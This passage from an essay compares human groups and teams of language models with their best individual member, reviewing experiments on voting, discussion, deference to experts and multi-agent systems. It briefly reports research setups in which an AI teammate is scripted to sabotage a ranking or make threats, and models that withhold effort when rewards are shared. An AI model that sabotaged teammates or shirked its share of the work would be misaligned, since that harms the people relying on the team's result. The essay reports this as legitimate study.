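More copies of Ann would never get past the design worth 50, so by the substitution test she differs in kind from the team of Ann and Ben. But Hong and Page assume that more time and more copies never help a solver who is stuck. Romaniega remarks that on this assumption a million Einsteins are no better than one. Real people can divide the work or have another idea the next day, and Ann could learn Ben's method. In the simulation, one solver with all twelve jumps would get stuck only where every possible group would too. So the difference is one of kind only if a solver can't learn the methods it lacks.

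On a puzzle that needs only one right answer, a person with any chance of success can replace a group by making enough attempts, so the group can differ in kind only from members who have no chance. Over a set of puzzles, the group may differ in kind from every member, if each can solve some that the others can't.

Averaging allows a more direct test, because researchers can ask one person the same question repeatedly. If the errors in that person's guesses were independent, a hundred of them would be as good as one guess each from a hundred people. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked people for figures such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States, then asked them, without warning, to guess again. Averaging a person's two guesses improved accuracy. The gain was about a tenth of what a second person's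 guess would have added when the repeat guess came immediately, and about a third when it came three weeks later.

A larger study suggests that averaging more guesses from the same person soon stops helping much. In 2018 Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem analysed 1.2 million guesses from three competitions with prizes. They found that averaging a large number of guesses from one person was hardly better than averaging one guess each from two people. This is because averaging doesn't remove an error that the person makes in every guess, and copies of that person would all make the same error.

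A crowd of ten therefore has an advantage that one person can't match just by guessing again, no matter how many times she does it. By the substitution test, this is a difference of kind if she can only guess. But she could use the extra time in other ways. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig found in 2009 that people's second guesses were more useful if they began by assuming that their first guess was wrong and thinking about why. At the fair in Plymouth, she could also have learned to judge cattle or waited for the butcher to weigh the ox.

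## Experiments on whether human groups beat their best member

The visitors who guessed the ox's weight never heard one another's reasons. People who talk can catch each other's mistakes and finish each other's ideas, but they can also waste time or agree on something false. Since the 1930s, psychologists have compared groups that talk with people who work alone to find out which effects are larger.

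In 1932 Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to a class of psychology students. Twenty worked in groups of four, and 21 worked alone. In the first puzzle, three husbands and their wives have to cross a river in a boat that holds three. Only the men can row, and no wife may be with another man unless her husband is there. In the second, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries. The third is to move a stack of three discs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

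The groups succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts, or 53%, and the individuals in 5 of 63, or 8%. Shaw thought the groups did better because their members corrected one another, and she had some evidence for this. Thirteen of the 21 individuals got the first move of the first puzzle wrong, but none of the groups did. AI Impacts reports that most of the suggestions groups rejected on two later problems, which nobody solved, were wrong, and that someone other than the proposer had usually spotted the mistake.

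### One able member per group

Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, asked how well Shaw's groups would have done if their members had not helped each other. Such a group would succeed whenever at least one of its four members could solve the puzzle alone and the others accepted the answer. Lorge and Solomon used the individuals' results to predict how often this would happen.

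| Puzzle | Individuals who solved it | Groups that solved it | Predicted for groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husbands and wives | 3 of 21 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 46% |
| Missionaries and cannibals | 0 of 21 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0% |
| Discs | 2 of 21 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 33% |

With only five groups, chance could easily explain the small differences on the first and third puzzles, but it is a less likely explanation for the difference on the second. If each person had a 10% chance of solving the second puzzle, all 21 individuals would fail about 11% of the time, and at least three of the five groups would succeed about 23% of the time. Both would happen only about 2.5% of the time.

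The total of eight successes is also less impressive than it looks, because all eight came from three of the five groups. Two groups solved all three puzzles, one solved two, and the other two solved none. Everyone did the puzzles in the same order, and Lorge and Solomon suggest that the groups may have learned more from one puzzle to the next than the individuals did.

In their second model, members can help each other in a limited way. Suppose a puzzle has two stages, and that 15% of people can do both, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and 55% neither. A group of four has a 48% chance of including someone who can do both, and a further 13% chance that nobody can do both but one member can do the first stage and another the second. The total of 61% is close to the 60% that Shaw observed on the first puzzle. This is weak evidence for the model, because Lorge and Solomon chose the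 percentages to fit. They proposed measuring the percentages by telling people who failed the first stage how to do it, then seeing whether they could finish.

The first model became the standard test of whether groups have only a quantitative advantage. It predicts how much better groups should do simply because they contain more people, as Hoppe explains in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*. If a group does no better than predicted, an experimenter could do as well by putting the same number of people in separate rooms and keeping the best answer.

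Lorge and Solomon treat both models as showing that the members' abilities alone can explain the groups' success, but the models differ on the substitution test. In the first, some member of a successful group could have solved the puzzle alone. In the second, a group can succeed when no member could, and a hundred copies of someone who can only do the first stage would never finish. That would be a difference of kind if extra time didn't help either, but someone stuck on a river-crossing puzzle today may well solve it tomorrow.

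### Breaking a code in threes

The strongest evidence that groups can beat their best member comes from a code-breaking game. The letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in random order. On each trial, the players propose a sum such as A + B, and the experimenter gives the answer in letters, such as F. The players then guess what one letter stands for, and the experimenter tells them whether they are right. The aim is to work out the whole code in as few trials as possible.

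Some sums are much more informative than others. Learning that A + B = F rules out some possibilities but usually doesn't identify any letter's digit. Adding all ten letters identifies two, because the digits from 0 to 9 add up to 45. If the answer is HC, then H is 4 and C is 5.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin and his colleagues gave two of these problems to individuals and to groups of two to five. They report in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006) that groups of three, four and five proposed more complex sums and needed fewer trials than the best of an equal number of individuals. This meets the stricter definition of strong synergy, which excludes ties. But pairs did no better than two people working separately, according to Scientific American, and groups of four or five did no better than groups of three.

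Groups larger than three did no better, which is surprising because five people are more likely than three to include someone very good at the game. Three people may already find most of the useful ideas, or larger groups may lose as much in discussion as they gain in talent.

Wiley and Jensen (2006), in *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, tested 30 individuals, 15 pairs and 10 groups of three on one such problem. Players had ten trials to break the code, and a failure counted as 11 trials.

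| Who played | Average trials |
|---|---|
| One person | 9.67 |
| A pair | 8.87 |
| Best of two individuals | 8.87 |
| A group of three | 6.7 |
| Best of three individuals | 8.5 |

The pairs did exactly as well as the better of two people working apart, while the groups of three needed almost two fewer trials than the best of three people working apart. This is a demanding comparison because Wiley and Jensen looked at the results before picking the best individuals, some of whom had probably been lucky.

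The groups of three also seemed to check their work better. Only 20% repeated a sum they had already tried, possibly in a different form, compared with 53% of pairs and 60% of individuals. But with so few groups, this difference could be due to chance.

Groups of three with one member who had solved an algebra problem did better than individuals who had solved it, but pairs with one such member did not. There were only four of these groups of three, so this is at best weak evidence that a third person helps a group use one member's skill.

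Neither study shows a difference of kind, because each counted trials, not person-hours. A lone player given the group's total thinking time before each trial could avoid repeating sums by checking each new one against the written record. She might also think of adding all ten letters.

### Four cards

Groups do even better on a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In one version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is E and 7, because a vowel on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose E and 4, but nothing on the back of the 4 could break the rule.

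In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9% of 32 students working alone solved the puzzle, compared with 75% of 20 groups of five or six. For an individual success rate of 9%, Lorge and Solomon's first model predicts that only 39 to 45% of groups that size would solve it. In half the groups, members first tried the puzzle alone, and some of these groups found the answer even though no member had chosen it alone.

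The comparison depends heavily on what share of people can solve the puzzle alone. If the true figure were 20%, the model would predict that 67 to 74% of groups would succeed, about what Moshman and Geil observed. But *Reasoning as a social competence* puts the usual figure at about 10%, so the people they tested alone were probably typical. A later study found success rates of 20% for individuals and 63% for groups. If those groups had four or five members, the chance of a group including at least one person who could solve the puzzle alone would be enough to explain the result.

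A group can find an answer that none of its members has if they have different parts of the argument. Suppose one person chooses E and 4, and another chooses only E. When the second asks what the 4 could reveal, the two discover that any letter on its back would be acceptable. A third person then asks the same question about the 7. This resembles Lorge and Solomon's second model, in which several people each supply a step.

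Friendly discussion isn't essential for this. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation* describes experiments on the card puzzle in which auctions between people with competing interests replaced discussion. People learned as much from the auctions as from group discussion, and in both cases could apply what they learned to new problems. The researchers attribute the learning to the pooling of information and the feedback people got from their payoffs.

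The group's advantage on this puzzle need not last, because a member who understands why the 7 matters can then solve similar puzzles alone. Before that, extra time may not help her much, since someone who feels sure that the answer is E and 4 has no reason to keep thinking. A group can give her a reason, and simply being told that her answer is wrong might too, but Moshman and Geil didn't test whether that would be enough.

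### Groups that only match their best member

On many other tasks, groups do about as well as their best member but no better. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* reports experiments in which people had to work out a hidden rule from examples. Groups did as well as the best individuals. They also came up with hypotheses that no member had proposed alone, but very few of these were correct.

Besedes, Deck and colleagues (2012), in *Free-Riding and Performance in Collaborative and Non-Collaborative Groups*, gave people tasks that resembled choosing an insurance policy. In one, an urn held 8 lime, 36 pink, 45 white and 11 green beads, and each of four options paid $20 if the experimenter drew one of the colours it covered. The best option was the one that covered the most beads. Individuals chose the best option in 72% of tasks, and groups of three who talked face to face chose it in 87%.

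If three people were each right 72% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 81% of the time, and at least one of them would be right 98% of the time. The groups scored between these two figures. Besedes and colleagues found no significant difference between a group's performance and what its best member would have achieved alone, and they conclude that groups combine existing knowledge without creating new knowledge. This describes these tasks reasonably well, since they require only careful addition, but it may not apply to tasks that require a new idea.

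The way a group makes decisions can also matter. In an experiment described in *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*, 333 students ranked 15 items by how much each would help them survive on the moon, first alone and then in groups of about four. Some groups learned, through an analogy, a rule that told them to identify their best member. They scored about three points better than that member on average, while groups in two other conditions scored 1.4 and 2.5 points worse. The successful groups must have done more than copy their best member, perhaps by asking who knew most about each item. Results varied so much that, by a rough estimate, more than a third of these groups still did worse than their best member. (Pappu and colleagues found that teams of AI systems did at least as well as their average member on this kind of task but fell short of their best.)

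Recent experiments on estimating quantities compare groups with averages of people's answers rather than with the best member. Stafford, in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, describes a 2025 preprint in which a team based in Buenos Aires asked groups of four to estimate figures such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. A group can average its members' guesses or break the problem into parts, for example by estimating how many storeys a building of that height would have and how tall a storey is. The groups that relied more on breaking the problem into parts made smaller errors.

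To check that the method was the cause, the researchers showed half of 60 groups a video telling them to break problems into parts and the other half a video telling them to share their guesses. The first half did better, though the effect was fairly small and Stafford thinks the experiment had too few groups. In another experiment, the researchers taught the method to people working alone, and the average of those people's answers was still less accurate than the answers of groups that used the method together. Discussion therefore improved accuracy more than averaging did, perhaps because members could correct a bad estimate of one part before it affected the final answer. But the groups may still have contained someone who would have done better alone.

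### What talking costs

Brainstorming is the best-known case of process loss. The advertising executive Alex Osborn, who popularised it in the 1950s, claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In 1958 Donald Taylor, Paul Berry and Clifford Block compared groups of four with nominal groups, each formed by pooling the ideas of four people who had worked alone. After duplicates were removed, the nominal groups had nearly twice as many ideas.

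The main reason seems to be that only one person can speak at a time. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe put people in separate rooms, with lights that showed when someone else was talking. People who had to wait for the others to finish produced about half as many ideas as people who could speak whenever they liked, even when those waiting couldn't hear the others. Groups whose members all type at the same time avoid much of this loss.

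Some of the loss comes from lower effort. Besedes and colleagues told some people that they belonged to a group of three and that the decisions of one randomly chosen member would determine everyone's payment. These people, who couldn't talk to one another, made the best choice in 67% of tasks, compared with 72% for people working only for themselves. On the more complex tasks, the figures were 47% and 65%. People apparently worked less hard when there was only a one in three chance that their effort would matter. The researchers didn't see this loss when groups could talk and decide together.

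Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Suppose three people have to choose between two candidates for a job. Erin has four strengths, which all three people know about. Dana has six, but each person knows about only two of them, with no overlap. Each person therefore sees four strengths in Erin and only two in Dana.

Discussion could correct this, but it may make things worse. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning each strength they know about, each of Erin's strengths has a 66% chance of coming up (1 − 0.7<sup>3</sup>), because any of the three people might mention it. Each of Dana's, which only one person knows, has a 30% chance. The group will hear an average of 2.6 of Erin's strengths and 1.8 of Dana's.

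In what psychologists call a hidden profile, information is divided among the members of a group so that nearly everyone starts out favouring the wrong option. A vote without discussion would therefore not help. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four chose a student president from three candidates. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate, but when the information was divided up, only 18% did. Li Lu and colleagues reviewed 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information.

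*The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration in performing complex tasks* (2023) reports that pairs gradually improved but in most situations did no better than individuals. When people who had trained alone switched to working in pairs, they lost more speed and efficiency than a partner added, even if the partner was an expert. On the most complex tasks, however, adding a well-trained partner improved accuracy.

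A group could suffer all of these losses and still differ in kind from its members on some other part of the task. It might find an argument that none of them could find alone, but waste half an hour doing it. So a disappointing overall score doesn't prove that interaction added nothing.

### When the task gets harder

Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, used one kind of task at five levels of complexity so that they could compare simple and complex tasks that didn't differ in other ways. People assigned students to rooms, trying to make the students as satisfied as possible while obeying rules such as "C and F can't live in the same room". A simple version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers measured complexity by how long a computer program took to find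 the best solution.

The researchers first tested 1,200 people individually. Some of these people then did five more tasks, either alone or in groups of three who communicated by text chat, and the researchers analysed 234 individuals and 196 groups. They compared each real group with a nominal group of three individuals, using four benchmarks: a random member and the members who had earlier scored highest, worked fastest and been most efficient. A manager would have to choose this way too, since nobody knows in advance who will do best on the next task.

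The quality of the groups' solutions showed weak but not strong synergy. Across all levels of complexity, groups scored higher than a random individual but about 0.08 standard deviations lower than the highest-scoring one, a difference barely large enough to rule out chance.

The groups had a clearer advantage in speed, but only on complex tasks, which they finished sooner than the highest-scoring individual. On the most complex task, they were as fast as the fastest individual. They were also more efficient than the most efficient individual on complex tasks, but not on simple ones. The University of Pennsylvania reports that as complexity rose, the gain in speed outweighed the loss in solution quality. Almaatouq's explanation is that the drawbacks of working in a team are fixed, while the benefits of dividing up the work grow as the task becomes more complex (MIT Sloan, 2021).

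However, Almaatouq and colleagues measure efficiency by dividing the score by elapsed time, not by the total hours worked. Suppose a group of three needs four minutes for a task that takes one person six. The group will finish three such tasks in 12 minutes, but three people who each take one will finish them all in six. The group is useful when there is only one urgent task, such as planning the response to a disaster. Taylor and William Faust noticed the same problem in 1952, using the game Twenty Questions. Groups did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs, and individuals used the fewest person-minutes per solution.

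Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together*, repeated the room-assignment experiment with 85 participants and found a different pattern. Individuals scored 94% of the maximum on both simple and complex tasks. Groups of three, talking by video, scored 100% on simple tasks and 90% on complex ones. The researchers conclude that working together reduced performance on complex tasks, and suggest that some members may have left the work to whoever was sharing the screen.

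This is weak evidence against Almaatouq and colleagues. The difference on complex tasks was not statistically significant. Each level of complexity had only seven groups, and the analysis appears to treat their 21 members as independent. The complex version, with eight students, six rooms and eight rules, was much simpler than the hardest task in the earlier study. Nederhand and colleagues also didn't measure time, so they couldn't have detected the gain in speed. In both studies, though, groups didn't beat the best individuals at finding good solutions to complex versions of this problem.

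### The world against a champion

In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess on the internet against more than 50,000 people. The crowd had 24 hours to vote on each move, and the move with the most votes was played. Four young players recommended moves, and many others posted analysis on a forum. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but said he had never put so much effort into a game.

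For about forty moves, the crowd followed the recommendations of one adviser, the fifteen-year-old Irina Krush. One able member and enough voters who recognised good advice could therefore explain much of the crowd's success. But Krush also used other people's analysis, and she probably could not have given Kasparov as much trouble alone. The crowd may have played better than its best member would have, but Krush did not play Kasparov alone on the same terms, so nobody can be sure.

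A larger crowd did better in 2025, when more than 143,000 people drew with Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, on Chess.com. They again had a day for each vote. The game used a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces, so memorised openings were of little use. It ended after six weeks, when the crowd repeated its moves to force the draw.

The crowd certainly played better than its average member, but it is much less clear that it played better than its best, because its opponent, Carlsen, was not a member. The crowd included strong players, any of whom might have drawn with so much time to think, and draws are common when both sides play carefully. Some voters may also have broken the rules by consulting chess programs. One draw is too little evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

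### A general ability of groups

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor, general intelligence. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues reported a similar factor for groups. In their two studies, 699 people worked in groups of two to five on visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations over limited resources.

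To extract such a factor, researchers calculate how strongly groups' scores on each pair of tasks are correlated. They then look for the weighted combination of scores that accounts for as much of the variation between groups as possible. With k tasks and the same correlation r between every pair, that combination accounts for a share of

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

In Woolley's first study, the correlation between groups' scores on different tasks averaged about 0.28. With five tasks, a single factor would then account for 42% of the variation in scores, compared with 20% if the tasks were unrelated. Woolley and her colleagues reported 43%. Groups that scored higher on this factor also played better at draughts against a computer.

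The members' own intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. In the combined data, the factor had a correlation of only 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with the highest member's, so each accounts for less than 4% of the variation between groups. Groups did better if they included more women, took more equal turns in speaking, and had members who were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes.

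Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta disputed this in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, they found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences in group performance. Neither the number of women nor equal turn-taking had the predicted effect. If they are right, a group's performance depends mainly on how intelligent its members are, and no separate group ability is needed to explain it.

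In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from Woolley's studies and later ones, and found only weak support for a single factor. They also warned that low effort could produce misleading correlations. If a few groups don't try, they will do badly on every task, and the tasks will seem to depend on a common ability even if they don't.

Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, answered in 2021 with a much larger analysis that combined 22 studies, covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and concluded that how members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The factor is hard to dismiss as an accident of one study, given a sample this large. But the disagreement with Bates and Gupta about individual intelligence is so large that it probably depends partly on the choice of tasks and participants,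 and a team with no stake in the result would be better placed to settle it.

Even an undisputed factor would not be evidence about whether groups differ in kind from individuals, because it describes differences between groups. Suppose every group beats its best member by ten points on every task. If we subtract 20 points from every group's scores, every group falls ten points short of its best member, but the correlations between tasks and the factor stay the same.

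## Experiments with groups of AI systems

Experiments on human groups are hard to control. People differ in unmeasured ways, tire or improve from one puzzle to the next, and remember puzzles they have already seen. Groups of language models avoid these problems. Researchers can make every member an identical copy, start each copy afresh on every question, give a team and a lone copy the same amount of computing, and record every message. But the results apply to particular models, which developers soon replace.

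### Thirty copies of one model

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 fairly small, freely downloadable models in teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. The copies first answered each question separately. The table shows results averaged over all 13 models.

| Test | One copy is right | At least one of 30 is right | Change in the vote's accuracy from 2 to 30 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 34.3% | 54.4% | +0.3 points |
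| The same with larger numbers | 18.0% | 28.9% | +1.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 29.7% | 47.1% | +1.3 |
| Hard general knowledge | 52.4% | 67.7% | +0.8 |
| School science | 83.1% | 88.4% | +0.8 |

Larger teams were much more likely to include a correct answer, but voting rarely selected it when doing so would have helped. A vote among copies of a model selects the answer the model gives most often. If the correct answer is 15, and a model answers 15 three times in ten and 12 the other seven, at least one of thirty copies will almost certainly answer 15, but 12 will nearly always win the vote.

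In two further rounds, each copy read its teammates' answers along with its own and could change its answer. On school arithmetic, this raised the score of teams of five from 34.1% to 61.9%. But the gain was almost the same with one teammate (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). This suggests that the gain didn't come from hearing other ideas, since 29 teammates should have provided more of them than one.

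A likelier explanation is that the second round let the copies reason before answering. The instructions were to give the answer first and the reasons afterwards, so most of the models couldn't do this in the first round. A lone copy that could write five times as much gained 12.4 points on the same test. Two of the models reason before answering regardless of the instructions, and in teams of five they gained only 3.2 and 6.7 points on average across the tests. Fortuna and Bertalanič didn't test a copy that revised its answer without seeing the others' answers, so we don't know how much the teammates contributed.

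The best team of five different models got 83.2% of questions right by voting, more than its average member (61.0%) but less than its strongest (86.8%). The team therefore showed weak synergy but not strong synergy. When every member has an equal vote, weaker members can outvote the strongest even when it is right.

### Compromising with the expert

A team that discusses a question could do better by working out which member to believe. Pappu and colleagues had four models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. They report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member on five academic tests, "even when told who the expert is", but their detailed results support a weaker claim.

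| Test | Best single model | Team | Team that knows the expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79% |

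The shortfalls of 6.3% to 41.1% compare the second column of scores with the last. The second column shows teams that did not know who the expert was, and the last shows a perfect judge who picks a right answer whenever any member has one. Compared with the best single model, the teams were at most two points behind on four of the tests, a gap that chance could easily produce with 100 questions. They did clearly worse only on MATH-500.

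Teams that knew which member was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests. The comparison is unfair because the researchers identified the expert on each question from the models' actual results, which gave the teams an indirect hint from the answer key. A team that always followed the hint would have scored about as high as the last column shows. Even with the hint, the teams scored about a quarter lower than that on Humanity's Last Exam.

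The stronger evidence that AI teams don't defer to experts comes from ranking tasks, such as the students' moon-survival exercise. The researchers gave one member the official experts' reasoning about every item. The team's error was 79% larger than that member's when the others didn't know who had it, and 82% larger when they did. In a similar task about a shipwreck, the figures were 56% and 59%. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human groups matched their expert once they knew who it was.

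In one discussion, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because the crew's spacesuits already controlled their temperature. A teammate agreed that this was a valid point, then proposed eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three ranking tasks, teams that compromised more scored further below their expert, and teams that deferred more came closer. This is only a correlation, but if compromise does lower scores, that would also explain why larger teams did worse, since each extra member reduces the expert's influence. Compromise also has a benefit, because a member instructed to sabotage the ranking did little damage. The ranking tasks used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, so newer models may be better at deferring.

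### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Teams can also divide up the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams of agents with a single agent. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search, and looks at the result. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program combined their results. In others they debated as equals. The remaining teams had a coordinator that handed out the work and checked it, and in some of these the agents also talked to each other. All the systems had the same tools and the same limit on total steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than the single agent.

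On financial analysis, the lone agent succeeded 34.9% of the time and the teams with a coordinator 63.1%, a relative improvement of 81%. The lone agent searched the news, then company filings, and ran out of steps before it had gone far into either, while a team could look into several sources at once.

Every kind of team did worse than a lone agent on a planning test in the game Minecraft. The lone agent succeeded 56.8% of the time, the best kind of team 34.6%, and agents working separately 17.0%. To make a stone wall, the lone agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone on the grid and crafted the wall. When a coordinator split the same job among three agents, one looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory they could all already see, and the third did the crafting. Under Amdahl's law, extra workers won't speed up a chain of dependent steps, but here they also lowered the success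 rate, because their messages used up steps that the lone agent could spend on the task.

The effects were smaller on the other four tests. No kind of team beat the lone agent by more than about 9%, and every kind did slightly worse at repairing software. Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. This is at best a rule of thumb, since their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in results. They also report that errors multiply 17-fold when agents work separately and about fourfold under a coordinator. These figures are estimates of the extra work that errors cause, and the share of tasks that failed was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high as for a single agent.

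The systems had the same step limit, so a larger allowance alone can't explain the gain on financial analysis. But the researchers didn't test whether the lone agent would catch up if given five or ten times as many steps, so the result doesn't show a difference of kind.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a task into much smaller parts. They used the disc puzzle that Shaw gave her students, but with 20 discs instead of three. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>20</sup> − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Language models that try to write out a whole solution usually fail beyond five or six discs, because one mistake ruins the rest of the solution.

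Meyerson's team asked a fresh copy of a model for each move and gave it only what it needed for that move. Further copies answered the same question until one answer was ahead by a fixed number of votes. The system threw out badly formatted answers, on the theory that a model that makes a formatting error has probably made an error in working out the move too.

Suppose a copy gives the right move with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. If an answer needs a lead of k votes, the right one wins with probability

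p<sup>k</sup> / (p<sup>k</sup> + (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>).

A copy that is right 99% of the time makes a mistake about once in 100 moves. With a required lead of three votes, the system makes a mistake about once in 970,000 moves, so it has a 34% chance of completing the puzzle. With a required lead of four, it makes a mistake about once in 96 million moves, and the chance is 99%. The real system used fairly small models and completed the puzzle without a mistake.

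Voting did very little for Fortuna and Bertalanič, but it works here because the right answer to a very small question is nearly always the most common one. It would fail at any step where most copies chose the same wrong move.

Meyerson and colleagues call this a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that the group solves a problem that a single agent can't. By the substitution test, though, the difference is one of degree, because the test allows both more copies of the same model and a record of the position. One copy could make all the moves in turn if it forgot each one afterwards, like Turing's worker with his notes. The system is close to a working version of Bostrom's dog house, in which the vote removes slips and somebody else supplies the procedure. Meyerson's team decided in advance what counted as a step, and they accept that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle.

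A single model can also contain something like a vote. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict the moves in online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. When the network nearly always played the move to which it gave the highest probability, it reached a rating of about 1,500. Weak players blunder in different ways but often agree on a sensible move, so the most likely move is roughly the one that would win a vote among them. A network trained on games between players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them in the same way, which the researchers attributed to less variety in the games.

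### Difficult teammates and silent crowds

A model that can solve a problem alone may fail to solve it in a team. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 240 tasks. Each model attempted every task alone with all the facts, then in a team that worked normally, and finally in a team where one member followed a script designed to cause trouble. The researchers counted only the tasks that the model had solved alone.

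In normal teams, the flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic still solved 96 to 98% of these tasks. Weaker models solved fewer, and the weakest solved only 65%. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a model that solves a borderline task once may fail it the next time even when working alone.

With the scripted teammate, scores fell by a further 20.2 to 46.6 points. These figures show how badly models cope with a difficult teammate, but are little evidence of how much teamwork ordinarily lowers scores. In one type of task, a teammate demanded its own way of splitting some goods and threatened to leave. The flagship models got the best deal for the team only 14% of the time. They succeeded in 74 to 94% of tests in which a teammate knew the decisive fact but didn't see that it mattered, as in a hidden profile. The benchmark can't show a team doing better than its members,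 because it leaves out every problem that the model couldn't solve alone.

People may work less hard when a group shares the reward, and so may some models. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a game in which an agent could earn 0.35 points by doing its own task, or give that up and pay a fee to discover a danger in its partner's task. The discovery was worth one point to the pair. With a fee of 0.10, an agent maximizing its own score should help if it would receive more than 45% of that point. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this logic almost perfectly, never helping just below the threshold and always helping just above it. Claude Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases in which helping lowered its own score. Both models understood the payoffs, so whether sharing rewards reduces effort depends on the model.

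The largest group in these experiments hardly worked together. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. They planted agents that looked like ordinary members to post exam questions, puzzles whose clues were spread over several contributions, and simple games such as counting in turn. The network did worse on the exam questions than a single leading model. Most posts got no reply. When agents did respond to the scattered clues, they often combined them correctly.

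This shows that a large population doesn't automatically become a group working on a problem. It is weak evidence about what two million agents could do if somebody organised them, because none of them had been asked to help. People on a social network might not give many useful replies to an exam question either.

### Voices inside one model

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these models reason well because they simulate a debate among several points of view, a "society of thought".

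Researchers collected the chains of reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote for 8,262 problems. Another language model read the chains and counted questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint, disagreements and reconciliations. It also estimated how many voices each chain contained, described each voice's personality and expertise, and assigned every word to one of them. In a chemistry problem, for example, it found five voices, including a sceptic who kept rechecking assumptions. After adjusting for length, questions followed by answers were 34 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's chains than in those of DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same training in reasoning.

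To check this method, the researchers gave the judging model transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual numbers. It assigned 82% of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check doesn't show whether the model would find only one voice in the notes of one person who keeps changing her mind.

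The causal test used a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The researchers looked for patterns of activity in the model that usually occur in conversation, and picked one associated with surprise, as in "Oh!". They strengthened this pattern while the model played a number game. In one round, the player has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model's success rate rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. Suppressing the pattern reduced it to 23.8%. Strengthening other, randomly chosen conversational patterns helped slightly more than strengthening random patterns unrelated to conversation.

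In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) say that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the reasoning models' advantage, and conclude that intelligence is social even within a single mind. Two of the three worked on the original study, which is more cautious. It says the social structure might contribute to how the model finds solutions, and leaves open whether the voices are a simulated group or one mind imagining a group.

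The caution is justified, because the model may just have checked its work more. The judge counted phrases such as "Wait, that can't be right" as a conflict between perspectives, but anyone doing arithmetic alone might write the same thing. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its result about six more times per chain, and go back and try another approach more often. In a number game with many possible combinations, this would help with or without a debate. The researchers estimate that such strategies explain only about a fifth of the gain, but the rest could come from anything they didn't count, not necessarily from a debate.

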